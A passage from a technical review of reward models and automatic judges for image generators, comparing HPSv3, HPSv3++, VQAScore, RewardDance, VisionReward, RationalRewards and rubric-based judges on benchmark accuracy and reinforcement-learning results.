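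The 2B model's poor results on other tests weaken that conclusion. On the ImageReward test it reached 57.9%, barely above CLIP-H with no preference training (57.1%), and it was less accurate than the trained CLIP-H on all three older tests. A model with more parameters and more input pixels shouldn't do worse after training on the same pairs, unless the training went poorly. Ma and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model and report one run of each. If a better rate would have helped the 2B model, the experiment overstates how much size matters.

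Capacity and resolution may also interact. A small language model might be unable to use the extra detail in a 448-pixel image, while a large one might depend on it. Training the 7B model on 224-pixel images would test this, but Ma and colleagues did not try it or state which input size CLIP-H used in the comparison.

Pretraining is the third possible cause. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, whereas Qwen2-VL learned to answer questions about pictures, read text in them and describe them at length. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size, scores 67.2% on HPDv3 when simply asked to choose between two images. That is slightly above HPSv2 and far above the 48.6% of CLIP-H without preference training. General pretraining at this scale evidently supplies much of what the older scorers had to learn from preference pairs. The evidence can't separate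 the effect of pretraining from that of size, because no one has trained a seven-billion-parameter CLIP model on these pairs.

### New pairs from Qwen-Image

HPSv3 is still used as a metric. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models that generate images and video for robotics, uses it alongside a CLIP-based aesthetic predictor. But none of HPSv3's training images come from Qwen-Image or its contemporaries. The HPSv3++ paper shows examples where HPSv3 scores off-topic or poor images above better ones from newer generators. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

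The remedy begins with a new dataset, HPDv3++. Its roughly 185,000 prompts are mostly in English, with nearly a third in Chinese, and give extra weight to sports, other activities and pictures containing text. Qwen-Image made six images for each prompt. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetic quality, which included anatomy, plausible physics and realistic texture as well as composition. Each best-worst choice became a preference pair. Filtering left about 117,000 aesthetic pairs and 95,000 prompt-following pairs.

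Both images in every new pair come from the same generator, while most HPDv3 pairs compare images from two different generators. Reinforcement learning also compares several images from one generator, so the new pairs are closer to the comparisons a reward model has to make.

### Learning new pairs without forgetting the old ones

The HPSv3++ team moved HPSv3 to a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then trained it on the new pairs. Ordinary training might have erased what it had learned from HPDv3, so they used a method called orthogonal gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out two gradients, which are lists of how much each parameter affects the loss. One (g_new) comes from a batch of HPDv3++ pairs and the other (g_ref) from a batch of HPDv3 pairs. If their dot product is positive, the same change helps with both datasets and training uses g_new as it is. Otherwise it removes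 the part that conflicts:

g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / |g_ref|²) g_ref

Take a model with only two parameters, with g_ref = (1, 1) and g_new = (3, −5). The dot product is −2 and |g_ref|² is 2, so

g_proj = (3, −5) + (1, 1) = (4, −4)

The dot product of this result with g_ref is 0, so a small step along it hardly changes the loss on the old pairs while still improving the predictions for the new ones. The protection is approximate because each reference batch contains only 16 pairs, two per GPU.

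After this stage, accuracy was about one point lower on HPDv3 and 12 points higher on the new text-following pairs. The team doesn't report a version trained without the projection, so we don't know how much the projection helped.

### Conditioning on the generator and the training step

A second stage makes the score depend on two more inputs. One is the generator's capability, which a new capability encoder estimates from the image. The other is how far the generator's reinforcement learning has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. According to the HPSv3++ model card, users should enter 0 for ordinary scoring and raise the value from 0.3 to 1 while training a generator.

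The two inputs act on the score head through a method called FiLM, which rescales and shifts its internal values:

h′ = γ(c, t) × h + β(c, t)

Here h is a list of values inside the score head, c is the estimated capability and t is the training progress. The learned functions γ and β produce one multiplier and one shift for each value in h.

The team froze the image encoder and language model during this stage. The rest of the model learned from the aesthetic pairs in HPDv3++ and from images without human votes. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image each made images for about 12,000 prompts. SDXL and FLUX.1-dev also made images for another 3,000 prompts at six points during reinforcement learning.

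One part of the loss teaches the scorer to rank images from different generators. Since these images have no human labels, the ranking presumably follows the known strength of the generators. Another part rewards a wide spread of scores among images for the same prompt:

spread loss = −ln(1 + standard deviation)

"Spread" here means the standard deviation of scores within a group of images, not the σ that HPSv3 predicts for a single score. Raising the spread from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 5 to 6 lowers it by only 0.15, so the incentive to separate scores weakens as they move apart. Other terms in the loss keep the spread near a target, which rises to 1.4 times its first-stage value at the end of reinforcement learning.

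The team's results on the new and old tests show what each stage added:

| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++ aesthetic | HPDv3++ text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 (Qwen2-VL-7B) | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 moved to Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage (HPSv3++) | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

HPSv3++ also gained 5.5 points over HPSv3 on GenAI-Bench, reaching 76.3%. It did slightly worse than HPSv3 on two tests made of older images, scoring 66.0% on ImageReward and 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic.

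### Could HPSv3++ be recognising the generator?

The second stage raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 10.2 points, although its only human labels were aesthetic judgements of Qwen-Image pictures. In that stage, the model learned to rank generators. HPDv3 often pairs an image from a weak generator with one from a strong generator, so a scorer could get many pairs right by recognising which generator made each image and preferring the stronger one, without judging the images themselves.

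Recognizing the generator can't help on the HPDv3++ test, where Qwen-Image made both images in each pair. The second stage still gained 4.4 points there on aesthetics and 8.3 on text-following, so generator recognition doesn't explain all of the improvement. But two more passes through the aesthetic training pairs could account for the aesthetic gain. The text-following gain is harder to explain, since this stage used no text-following labels. Annotators may often have chosen the same image as best for both aesthetics and text-following. If so, an aesthetic training pair could be identical to a text-following test pair. The team don't state whether they kept test prompts out of both training sets.

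A comparison of three capability encoders is evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion, that recognising the generator is enough to pick the preferred image. The team trained one encoder to recognise the source generator and then froze it, and accuracy on HPDv3 was only 77.8%. Accuracy rose to 81.8% when the encoder could keep learning, and to 86.7% when it started from random values. If recognising the generator were enough, the frozen encoder should have done much better. Accuracy on the Qwen-Image pairs rose in the same order, which suggests that the trainable encoders had also learned something about quality.

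The capability estimate may be the same for both images in a pair. During training, all images in a group share one estimate, so it can't directly favour either image. *HPSv3++ — bitsandbytes NF4*, an unofficial compressed copy of the model, comes with a warning that images processed together can affect the conditioning. An image's score may therefore depend on the other images in its batch, which would be undesirable in a metric. The score head could also have learned to recognise generators from the ranking loss, without help from the encoder.

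Recognizing which generator made an image probably accounts for some of the 10.2 points, since the gain on aesthetic pairs from a single generator was less than half as large. The HPDv3 test file lists each image's generator, so a direct check would be easy. One could predict the winner of every pair from the two generators' average win rates alone and compare the accuracy with 86.7%.

### Automatic judges and the test they filtered

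The HPDv3++ test is easier than a random sample of Qwen-Image pairs would be. Each pair contains the best and worst of six images, which removes most close calls, and filtering then removed more of them. Annotators produced about 164,000 aesthetic and 145,000 text-following pairs, which cleaning cut by 29% and 34% respectively. Part of the cleaning dealt with duplicates and faulty prompts. The rest dropped pairs where HPSv3 and a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, both disagreed with the annotators.

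Some of the dropped labels were surely mistakes, but others may have been sound human judgements that both models got wrong. Those cases are the most important to include in a test, but they are missing from the test pairs as well as the training pairs because both come from the same filtered collection.

The effect on HPSv3's own result could be large. If the judges removed a share f of the pairs, HPSv3 had by definition got all of them wrong, and its accuracy rose from a to

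a / (1 − f)

If f is 10%, an accuracy of 67% becomes 74.5%, which is HPSv3's accuracy on the aesthetic test. The team don't report how many pairs the judges removed.

This may explain why the newer base model seemed to make HPSv3 worse. Moving to Qwen3-VL-8B raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 0.7 points but lowered it by 7.3 on the new aesthetic pairs and 5.9 on the text-following ones. The original HPSv3 had helped to filter the test, which removed many of the pairs it misjudged. The version on Qwen3-VL-8B would misjudge partly different pairs, and more of those would have stayed in. The team offer no explanation, and the drop could also come from a poorly adapted version or from chance in a single training run. If the filter is the reason, HPSv3's 74.5% is inflated, and the first stage's gains over the Qwen3-VL version are a better measure of the new data's effect.

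### Shrinking scores during reinforcement learning

The HPSv3++ paper also criticizes how HPSv3 behaves during reinforcement learning. As training proceeded, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which the paper interprets as HPSv3 losing its ability to tell good images from bad. With HPSv3++, the standard deviation rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

The team's own account partly supplies a less worrying explanation for the fall. Reinforcement learning makes a generator's images more alike, and a good scorer should give similar images similar scores. A standard deviation of 0.82 is also not small. An image one standard deviation above the mean scores 1.64 points higher than an image one standard deviation below it, which predicts an 84% chance that the higher-scoring image is preferred.

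A wider spread of scores also doesn't prove better judgement. The team scored the same images with HPSv3++ several times, changing only the value for training progress. As that value went from 0 to 1, the average spread grew from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image and from 1.24 to 1.60 for SDXL. Stretching all the gaps between scores equally would have no effect on GRPO training, so the change could matter only if it altered the order or relative spacing of the images.

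An experiment on the first-stage model gives limited support to the spread loss. Training the model to widen the spread on unlabelled images did not improve its HPDv3 accuracy, which stayed at about 77.5% for 3,000 steps, while training it to narrow the spread lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 75.5%.

### HPSv3++ as a reward model

To test HPSv3++ where it is meant to help, the team trained three generators with each scorer as the reward and otherwise identical settings. They used GenEval to measure how well each generator followed prompts:

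| Generator | Reward model | Before training | Highest score | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 | 0.968 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 | 0.903 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 | 0.871 | 0.803 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 | 0.873 | 0.831 |

The clearest benefit of HPSv3++ is on FLUX.1-dev, where training with HPSv3 eventually damaged the generator's ability to follow prompts and training with HPSv3++ did not. On SDXL, both rewards did damage. On Qwen-Image, the newest of the three generators, HPSv3++ led until step 300 but had lost its lead by step 400. CLIP similarity also fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3 on Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. The team acknowledge that generators can still exploit HPSv3++, for instance through repetitive patterns and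 subtle structural errors.

Twelve people then compared images from the two trained versions of Qwen-Image on 100 prompts, choosing the image that matched the prompt better and had better overall quality. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. Even if each prompt counts as a single comparison, the standard error is about four points, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

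But the study did not include the original Qwen-Image, so the HPSv3++ version may have improved on it or may only have deteriorated less than the HPSv3 version. The second is a serious possibility because the team used aggressive settings for Qwen-Image, which they report make both scorers more prone to reward hacking. With milder settings, they found the difference between the two versions much harder to see.

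## Vision-language models that answer questions or explain their scores

HPSv3 gets its score from a small network attached to a vision-language model. Such a model can also score an image through its normal text output. The score can be the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question. The model can also work through a long checklist, write a critique alongside its scores, or follow a written rubric without special training. The strongest general-purpose models now predict people's choices better than the specialised scorers on some tests. However, there is little evidence that a model's written reasons produce its scores.

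The example for every method is the same invented image, with the prompt "a baker holding a sign that reads FRESH BREAD". The lighting is attractive and the baker looks convincing, but the sign reads "FRESH BRAED" and one hand has six fingers.

### The probability of "yes"

The simplest method is VQAScore (VQA stands for visual question answering), which Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*. It puts the prompt into a fixed question, which asks whether the figure shows the prompt and requests a yes or no. The score is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

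VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

A language model gives every possible next word a raw value, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that for the baker picture "Yes" has a logit of 2, "No" has a logit of 1, and every other word is negligible. The score is e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. For a second picture with a correctly spelled sign, the logits might be 4 and 1, which gives 0.95. The model would answer "yes" to both pictures, but the probabilities correctly rank the second higher. The probabilities are useful because many models answer "yes" too readily. Lin and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, tended to answer "yes" to 80% of questions whose correct answer was "no" in one set.

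Their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, joins CLIP's image encoder to FlanT5, a language model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on 665,000 public question-answering examples and no human preferences. They tested it on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions that are easy to confuse. A scorer passes an item only if it matches every image and caption correctly. They also tested it on 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, chosen by hand to exclude noisy labels and explicit content.

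| Scorer | Winoground items passed | Accuracy on 100 Pick-a-Pic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 50% |
| HPSv2 | 4.0% | 69% |
| PickScore | 6.8% | 70% |
| CLIP similarity | 7.8% | 76% |
| ImageReward | 12.8% | 75% |
| VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | 46.0% | 84% |
| People | 85.5% | – |

The older scorers do worse than guessing on Winoground. To pass an item, a scorer must score one image higher for the first caption and the other image higher for the second. A scorer that gives the same image the higher score both times always fails. Preference training may encourage this, because an image's attractiveness doesn't depend on the caption.

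VQAScore did far better than CLIP's similarity score while using the same kind of image encoder. The encoder's output therefore contains information about who is doing what in a picture that the similarity score doesn't use. But VQAScore's model, CLIP-FlanT5, differs from CLIP in both training task and size, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

Asking about the whole prompt also worked better than splitting it up. Davidsonian, an earlier method, uses a language model to break the prompt into simple questions. With CLIP-FlanT5 answering them, it passed 9.8% of the Winoground items. Its questions could lose the prompt's meaning. For a scene with one happy person and one angry one, it asked whether "the someone" was happy. *DEPICT* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding VQAScore's question to a set of generated ones.

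Lin and colleagues note that VQAScore does not measure aesthetics. In the baker picture, the misspelled sign could lower the score, but the sixth finger is unlikely to, because the prompt does not mention hands.

### RewardDance and the size of the reward model

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, applied the same idea to human preferences. Their model takes two images made from one prompt, along with written criteria, and answers whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is again the probability of "yes":

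reward = P("yes" | reference image, new image, prompt, instructions)

If the reference shows a baker with a correct sign, the model might give "no" a logit 1.4 higher than "yes". The misspelled picture then gets a reward of 1 / (1 + e^1.4), or 0.20. As training improves the generator's spelling, the reward should rise towards 0.5, which means the new image is as good as the reference.

The generator makes up to 16 images per prompt, RewardDance compares them in pairs, and the winners become the references. Using the best two of 16 as references gave a final prompt-match score of 83.6, compared with 80.6 for the worst two.

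In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. They trained five versions of InternVL, a family of vision-language models, and used each to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. People then checked whether the images generated from 240 prompts showed each prompt's key elements.

| Reward model size | Accuracy on held-out pairs of its own | Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | FLUX.1-dev prompt match | Seedream 3.0 prompt match |
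|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models mostly produced better generators, which supports the view that model capacity limited the older scorers. Increasing the reward model from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters added 9.9 points for Seedream, the stronger generator, but only 2.9 for FLUX.1-dev. A smaller version of Seedream also gained less than the full version from the last increase in reward model size.

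Accuracy on preference pairs explains only part of this. Between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy on other datasets rose by less than three points, while Seedream's score rose by almost seven. The human checks measured how well images matched their prompts, not how much people liked them, so the experiment is weaker evidence about aesthetic judgement. Models within a family can also differ in their image encoders and pretraining as well as in size.

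Wu and colleagues argue that a score head is a poor fit for a language model, because pretraining taught the model to predict words. In their own test, though, the choice of output changed the result much less than the size of the model did. With an 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the score head with the probability of "yes" raised the result for FLUX.1-dev from 70.8 to 71.6 and for Seedream from 80.7 to 81.0. Adding a reference image raised them further, to 73.0 and 81.6.

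### A checklist with learned weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses 61 yes/no questions instead of a single question. The researchers had annotators rate 48,000 images on scales covering composition, quality, fidelity and safety, then turned each scale into yes/no questions. The five questions about hands cover whether the image contains any and whether they are perfect, essentially correct, free of obvious errors, and free of serious errors. Annotators' yes/no answers agreed 89% of the time.

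The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language model CogVLM2 on 97,680 of these questions, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common. The score is a weighted count of the "yes" answers:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁

Each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weights come from logistic regression on 44,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula. During fitting, the procedure resets any negative weight to zero, so a good answer can never lower the score.

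Four of the questions, with invented weights, show how the baker picture gets its score:

| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the main subject prominent? | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Are the lighting and shadows beautiful? | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Are the human hands essentially correct? | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| Do the human hands avoid serious errors? | Yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The total is 1.3. Correcting the hand would raise it to 1.8, and a gap of 0.5 predicts that 62% of people would prefer the corrected picture. Unlike a CLIP-based score, this total can be traced to particular answers.

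VisionReward's checklist for still images has no questions about lettering, although its video checklist has some. The misspelled sign can therefore affect the image's score only through prompt match, which VisionReward measures with VQAScore.

| Scorer | HPSv2 test | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 69.7% | 56.5% |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 57.6% |
| VisionReward | 81.7% | 59.5% |
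| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 55.6% |

MonetBench is Xu and colleagues' own test, with 500 pairs of images from SDXL. The sampling error is about two points, so VisionReward's lead over PickScore there may be due to chance. On the HPSv2 test, VisionReward is less accurate than HPSv2. VQAScore comes last on that test, as expected, because it measures only how well an image matches its prompt.

VisionReward's limited advantage over the older scorers may come from its data. It uses a newer kind of model, but all of its annotated images come from the older ImageReward, HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic collections. Updating its weights would take little data, since accuracy on the HPSv2 test was 77.6% with only 200 preference pairs and stopped improving at about 4,000.

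### Critiques learned from preference labels

UnifiedReward, the scorer that darkened FLUX.1-dev's images in the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, is a vision-language model trained on more than a million examples. The name covers several models, including later ones that write out their reasoning. Wu and colleagues list UnifiedReward among models that generate their judgements as text and learn from written reasoning, while *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups it with scorers that output an unexplained number.

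RationalRewards was designed from the start to write critiques. Its base model is Qwen3-VL-8B, and its training data are 80,000 preference pairs, of which 50,000 are for text-to-image generation and 30,000 for image editing. The pairs record only which image people preferred, so Wang and colleagues needed a way to obtain reasons. They used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, as a teacher:

1. The teacher sees both images and is told which one people preferred. It writes a comparison and scores each image from 1 to 4 on prompt match, visual quality and any lettering. For edited images, it also scores how well the edit preserves the original.
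2. The teacher then reads its comparison without the label and says which image the text favours. If the answer differs from the human choice, the comparison is discarded. About 72% survive.
3. The smaller model learns to write the surviving comparisons without seeing the label.

For single images, the teacher rewrites its comparison as an assessment of one picture, and the smaller model trains on those too.

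The procedure follows from a standard inequality. Let x be the prompt and images, y the human choice and z the written comparison:

log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

Here q is the teacher, which is given the choice, and P is the smaller model in training, which isn't. The first term on the right is high when the choice is easy to recover from the comparison, and step 2 selects comparisons for this. The second term measures how far the teacher's comparisons differ from those the smaller model would write on its own, and step 3 reduces that difference.

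For example, people might compare the flawed baker picture with one that has a correct sign, and prefer the correct one. The teacher might write that the first picture misspells "BREAD" and score the two signs 2.0 and 4.0. The teacher can identify the preferred image from that text alone, so the comparison stays in the training data.

The filter in step 2 is weaker than it sounds because the comparison already includes scores and a winner for each aspect, which make the overall winner easy to recover. A comparison that gave false reasons for the right choice would also pass, because under the written instructions for this step, the teacher judges from the text.

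The accuracy figures below come from two sets of human preferences. (This GenAI-Bench is a different benchmark from the designers' prompt set of the same name.)

| Judge | MM-RewardBench2 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no preference training | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.8% | 67.9% |
| RationalRewards, 8B | 64.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, no preference training | 64.1% | 66.9% |
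| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 73.1% |

RationalRewards matches its teacher on the first benchmark and beats it on the second with a quarter of the parameters. Wang and colleagues say it surpasses all open scorers that output only a number, but they leave out HPSv3. In other papers, HPSv3 scores 60.2% on MM-RewardBench2, four points below RationalRewards, and 70.8% on GenAI-Bench, one point above it. The GenAI-Bench comparison is rough, since the teams may have treated ties differently.

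### Using a critique to revise the prompt

A critique can also improve an image without changing the generator. RationalRewards scores the image, explains its faults and writes a new prompt. If any score is below 3.0, the generator makes one more image from that prompt.

The baker picture might get 3.2 for prompt match, 2.6 for visual quality and 2.0 for lettering. The new prompt could ask for a natural hand with five fingers and for the words FRESH BREAD in large, correctly spelled capitals. When RationalRewards is used as a reward model, it averages the scores, giving 2.6 for this picture.

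Wang and colleagues tested the revisions on PICA-Bench, which measures whether edited images follow physical rules, such as how reflections and shadows behave. They also tried a tool that expands the prompt before an image is generated.

| Prompt | FLUX.1 Kontext | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| Expanded in advance | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Revised after a critique | 48.1 | 55.7 |

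Expanding the prompt in advance produced more than half of FLUX.1 Kontext's gain, but only about a fifth of Qwen-Image-Edit's. The critique may not account for all of the rest, because the loop replaces only low-scoring images, and a second attempt at a bad image will often be better by luck. A fairer control would regenerate the same images with the original prompt.

RationalRewards also worked well as a reward model. Training FLUX.1-dev with it raised the generator's score on a prompt-following benchmark from 61.0 to 70.3. Using the untrained 32-billion-parameter teacher as the reward gave 66.5, and a conventional numerical reward gave 60.1. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved by a similar amount overall, but its lettering score fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though RationalRewards scores lettering.

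### A general-purpose model with a rubric

A capable general-purpose model can also judge images without preference training. *VIEScore* (2023), an early example, found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters much better than the other models it tested. The raters' agreement with each other was only about 0.5.

*VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rubric. The benchmark tests whether generators can combine several reference pictures while following layouts, arrows and poses. The judge explains its reasoning and then gives six scores from 1 to 10. Some errors cap a score. For instance, an image that ignores a written requirement cannot score above 5 for following the text. The rubric sets no caps for visual quality and describes it in only two sentences, as whether the image is appealing and coherent.

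Under a similar rubric, a judge might first give the baker picture 8 for following the text, then lower the score to 5 after detecting the misspelled sign. The score for visual quality could stay at 8. The rubric has no effect on faults that the judge misses.

Wang and colleagues warn that untrained judges are inconsistent and may give quite different scores to images of similar quality when scoring them separately. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the random part of this inconsistency, but would require more model calls per image.

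### GPT-5 against LAION-Aesthetics on 168 images

Oshima and colleagues collected human ratings for 168 randomly chosen images from their benchmark. They compared the visual quality ratings with those of three judges in one table and with LAION-Aesthetics scores in another. The two tables almost certainly cover the same sample, since both use 168 images with human quality ratings, but the paper doesn't say so directly.

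| Compared with human quality ratings | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics version 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Other human ratings | 0.57 | 0.60 |

A 2022 predictor that is essentially a single weighted sum did as well as two of the three modern judges on Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order.

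With only 168 images, each correlation is imprecise. The usual 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.66 for GPT-5 and from 0.37 to 0.60 for LAION-Aesthetics. Because both models scored the same images, testing the gap directly is more informative than comparing these intervals. Given the correlation between the two models' scores (0.68 Pearson, 0.60 Spearman), the standard error of the gap is about 0.05 on either measure. The Pearson gap of 0.07 could easily be due to chance, but the Spearman gap of almost 0.20 is between three and four standard errors. GPT-5 therefore probably ranks images better than LAION-Aesthetics, though its advantage may not be large.

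This calculation somewhat understates the uncertainty because it treats the images as independent, even though they come from only a few generators. Those generators' average quality scores also range widely, from 4.7 to 8.9, and including weak generators can raise this correlation, just as it does in rankings of whole generators. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a scorer can choose between two excellent images for the same prompt.

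All three judges also agreed with LAION-Aesthetics more closely than people did, with Pearson correlations of 0.55 to 0.68, compared with 0.50 for people. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of this. But *Lost in Read-out* (2026) found a similar tendency in five vision-language models that rated the technical quality of photographs. Among images that people rated equally, the models gave higher ratings to colourful images and lower ratings to sharp ones. Four of the five also favoured images that the LAION predictor scores highly.

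This bias came partly from the way the models answered. A simple predictor trained on a model's internal state showed less of it than the model's stated rating did, so the internal state contained better information about quality than the rating. This supports reading the internal state directly, as HPSv3's score head does.

### Gradients and cost

A probability changes smoothly as the pixels change, so VQAScore and RewardDance can supply gradients to a generator. Wu and colleagues used RewardDance this way. VisionReward as published cannot supply these gradients because it rounds its answers to 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel almost always leaves every answer the same, so the gradient is zero. Adding up the probabilities of "yes" instead would restore the gradient.

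RationalRewards and rubric-based judges generate text by selecting one word at a time, which also prevents gradients from passing from the score back to the image's pixels. Image generators therefore have to be trained with methods that need only the score. Wang and colleagues used a method that, like GRPO, compares the scores of several images for each prompt. Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to select training pairs, keeping a pair only if one image was at least as good as the other in every dimension.

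| Method | Base model | Main training data | Work per image | Supplies gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5, with an 11-billion-parameter language model | 665,000 question-answering examples | One question | Yes |
| RewardDance | InternVL, 1 to 26 billion parameters | Preference pairs with written reasons | One comparison | Yes |
| VisionReward | CogVLM2 | 97,680 yes/no answers, then 44,000 pairs for the weights | Up to 61 questions | No |
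| RationalRewards | Qwen3-VL-8B | 80,000 pairs before filtering | About 0.4 seconds for a critique and new prompt | No |
| Rubric-based judging | GPT-5, Gemini or similar | None for this task | One long answer | No |

The 0.4 seconds is probably an average over many images processed together, and it doesn't include generating the second image. During reinforcement learning, RationalRewards used eight of the 16 GPUs, so scoring took as much hardware as training the generator.

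### Whether the reasons produce the score

Wang and colleagues argue that RationalRewards is hard to exploit because it must justify a score before giving it. Their instructions for comparing two images do put the justification first, but those for scoring a single image, the case that matters for reinforcement learning, put each score before its justification. A language model writes from left to right, so a score cannot depend on words that come after it. The first score, for prompt match, follows only a short restatement of the request. Each later score could draw on the justifications for earlier scores, but not on its own.

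Their ablation doesn't settle the matter either. They trained a second model on critiques that the teacher wrote without knowing which image people preferred. Its accuracy was 57.4% on MM-RewardBench2 and 59.3% on GenAI-Bench, well below RationalRewards' 64.2% and 69.8%. Both models write critiques, so the difference shows the value of the human labels and the filter, not of the reasoning. On MM-RewardBench2, the second model was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B with no extra training, so learning to write critiques was not enough to make it a good judge.

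*RewardDance* comes closer to testing the reasoning itself. When Wu and colleagues added written reasons from a stronger model to the training data, Seedream's prompt-match score rose from 81.6 to 83.6. But the version they used as a reward model answers "yes" or "no" first, and the reward is the probability of that first word, so the reasons helped only during training. Training on them may have helped the model learn what to look for, such as the colour of a dog's ears, which a label alone doesn't show.

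To test whether the written reasons affect the score, a researcher could have the model write its justification for the baker picture first, change "the sign is misspelled" to "the sign is correct", and let the model continue from there to the score. If the lettering score rose, the model would be using its written reasons, whereas a score that stayed at 2.0 would be coming from the image. A second test could train two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 80,000 pairs, one to write critiques and the other to output only a number. Equal accuracy would mean that writing critiques doesn't help the model predict preferences, though the critiques could still be useful for revising prompts.

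## Where vision-language scorers still fail, and scorers built from image generators

Scorers built on vision-language models still make large errors. When comparing two well-made posters, HPSv3 picks the better one less than half the time, and some general-purpose models mostly pick whichever image comes first. One possible explanation is that the image encoder discards detail before the language model receives it. Three papers from 2026 avoid that encoder by building scorers from image generators. The best of these scorers matches HPSv3 on HPSv3's own test, and they can take less compute to run. However, the evidence that they do well because they capture more detail is weak, and the errors on posters come mostly from training data.

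### The encoder bottleneck

*DRM*, from May 2026, argues that a VLM's image encoder, like CLIP's, keeps what a picture contains but loses some of how it looks, because it learned by matching pictures with text. In this account, the language model can't recover any composition, structure or texture that the encoder left out, because it works only from the encoder's output.

A larger input does not remove this problem, because even a full-size picture has to pass through the encoder. Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL accept pictures at any resolution, so a scorer built on them doesn't have to shrink pictures, although HPSv3 does. The encoder can be trained further, however, and HPSv3's training adjusted every parameter of the model, including the encoder's.

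A direct test would be to run one VLM scorer on the same image pairs at full and reduced size. Posters offer an indirect test, because people judge them partly by small lettering and layout.

### HPSv3 on posters

*PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers on two sets of poster pairs. The easier set has 517 pairs from versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose posters vary widely in quality. The harder set has 1,223 pairs from Seedream 3.0, Seedream 4.0 and a fast version of Qwen-Image. Four professional annotators reviewed every pair, and the sets include only pairs on which at least three agreed.

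| Scorer | Easier posters | Harder posters |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| HPSv2 | 70.8% | 43.7% |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| HPSv3 | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| PosterReward | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Of the existing scorers, HPSv3 is the most accurate on the easier posters and the least accurate on the harder ones, where it is right 41.2% of the time. The sampling error on the harder set is about 1.4 points, so this is clearly worse than a scorer that missed the relevant differences altogether, which would be right about half the time. HPSv3 must be responding to something that distinguishes the better posters from the worse ones, but it tends to score the worse ones higher.

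The supplement to *PosterReward* reports that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward improved the model's headlines but also added a lot of illegible small print resembling film credits. HPSv3 may reward dense lettering even when it is illegible.

Lai and colleagues also trained the same kind of scorer, Qwen3-VL-8B with a score head, on different data:

| Training pairs | HPDv3 test | Easier posters | Harder posters |
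|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from HPDv3 | 75.8% | 57.0% | 34.1% |
| 70,000 pairs of posters | 63.9% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
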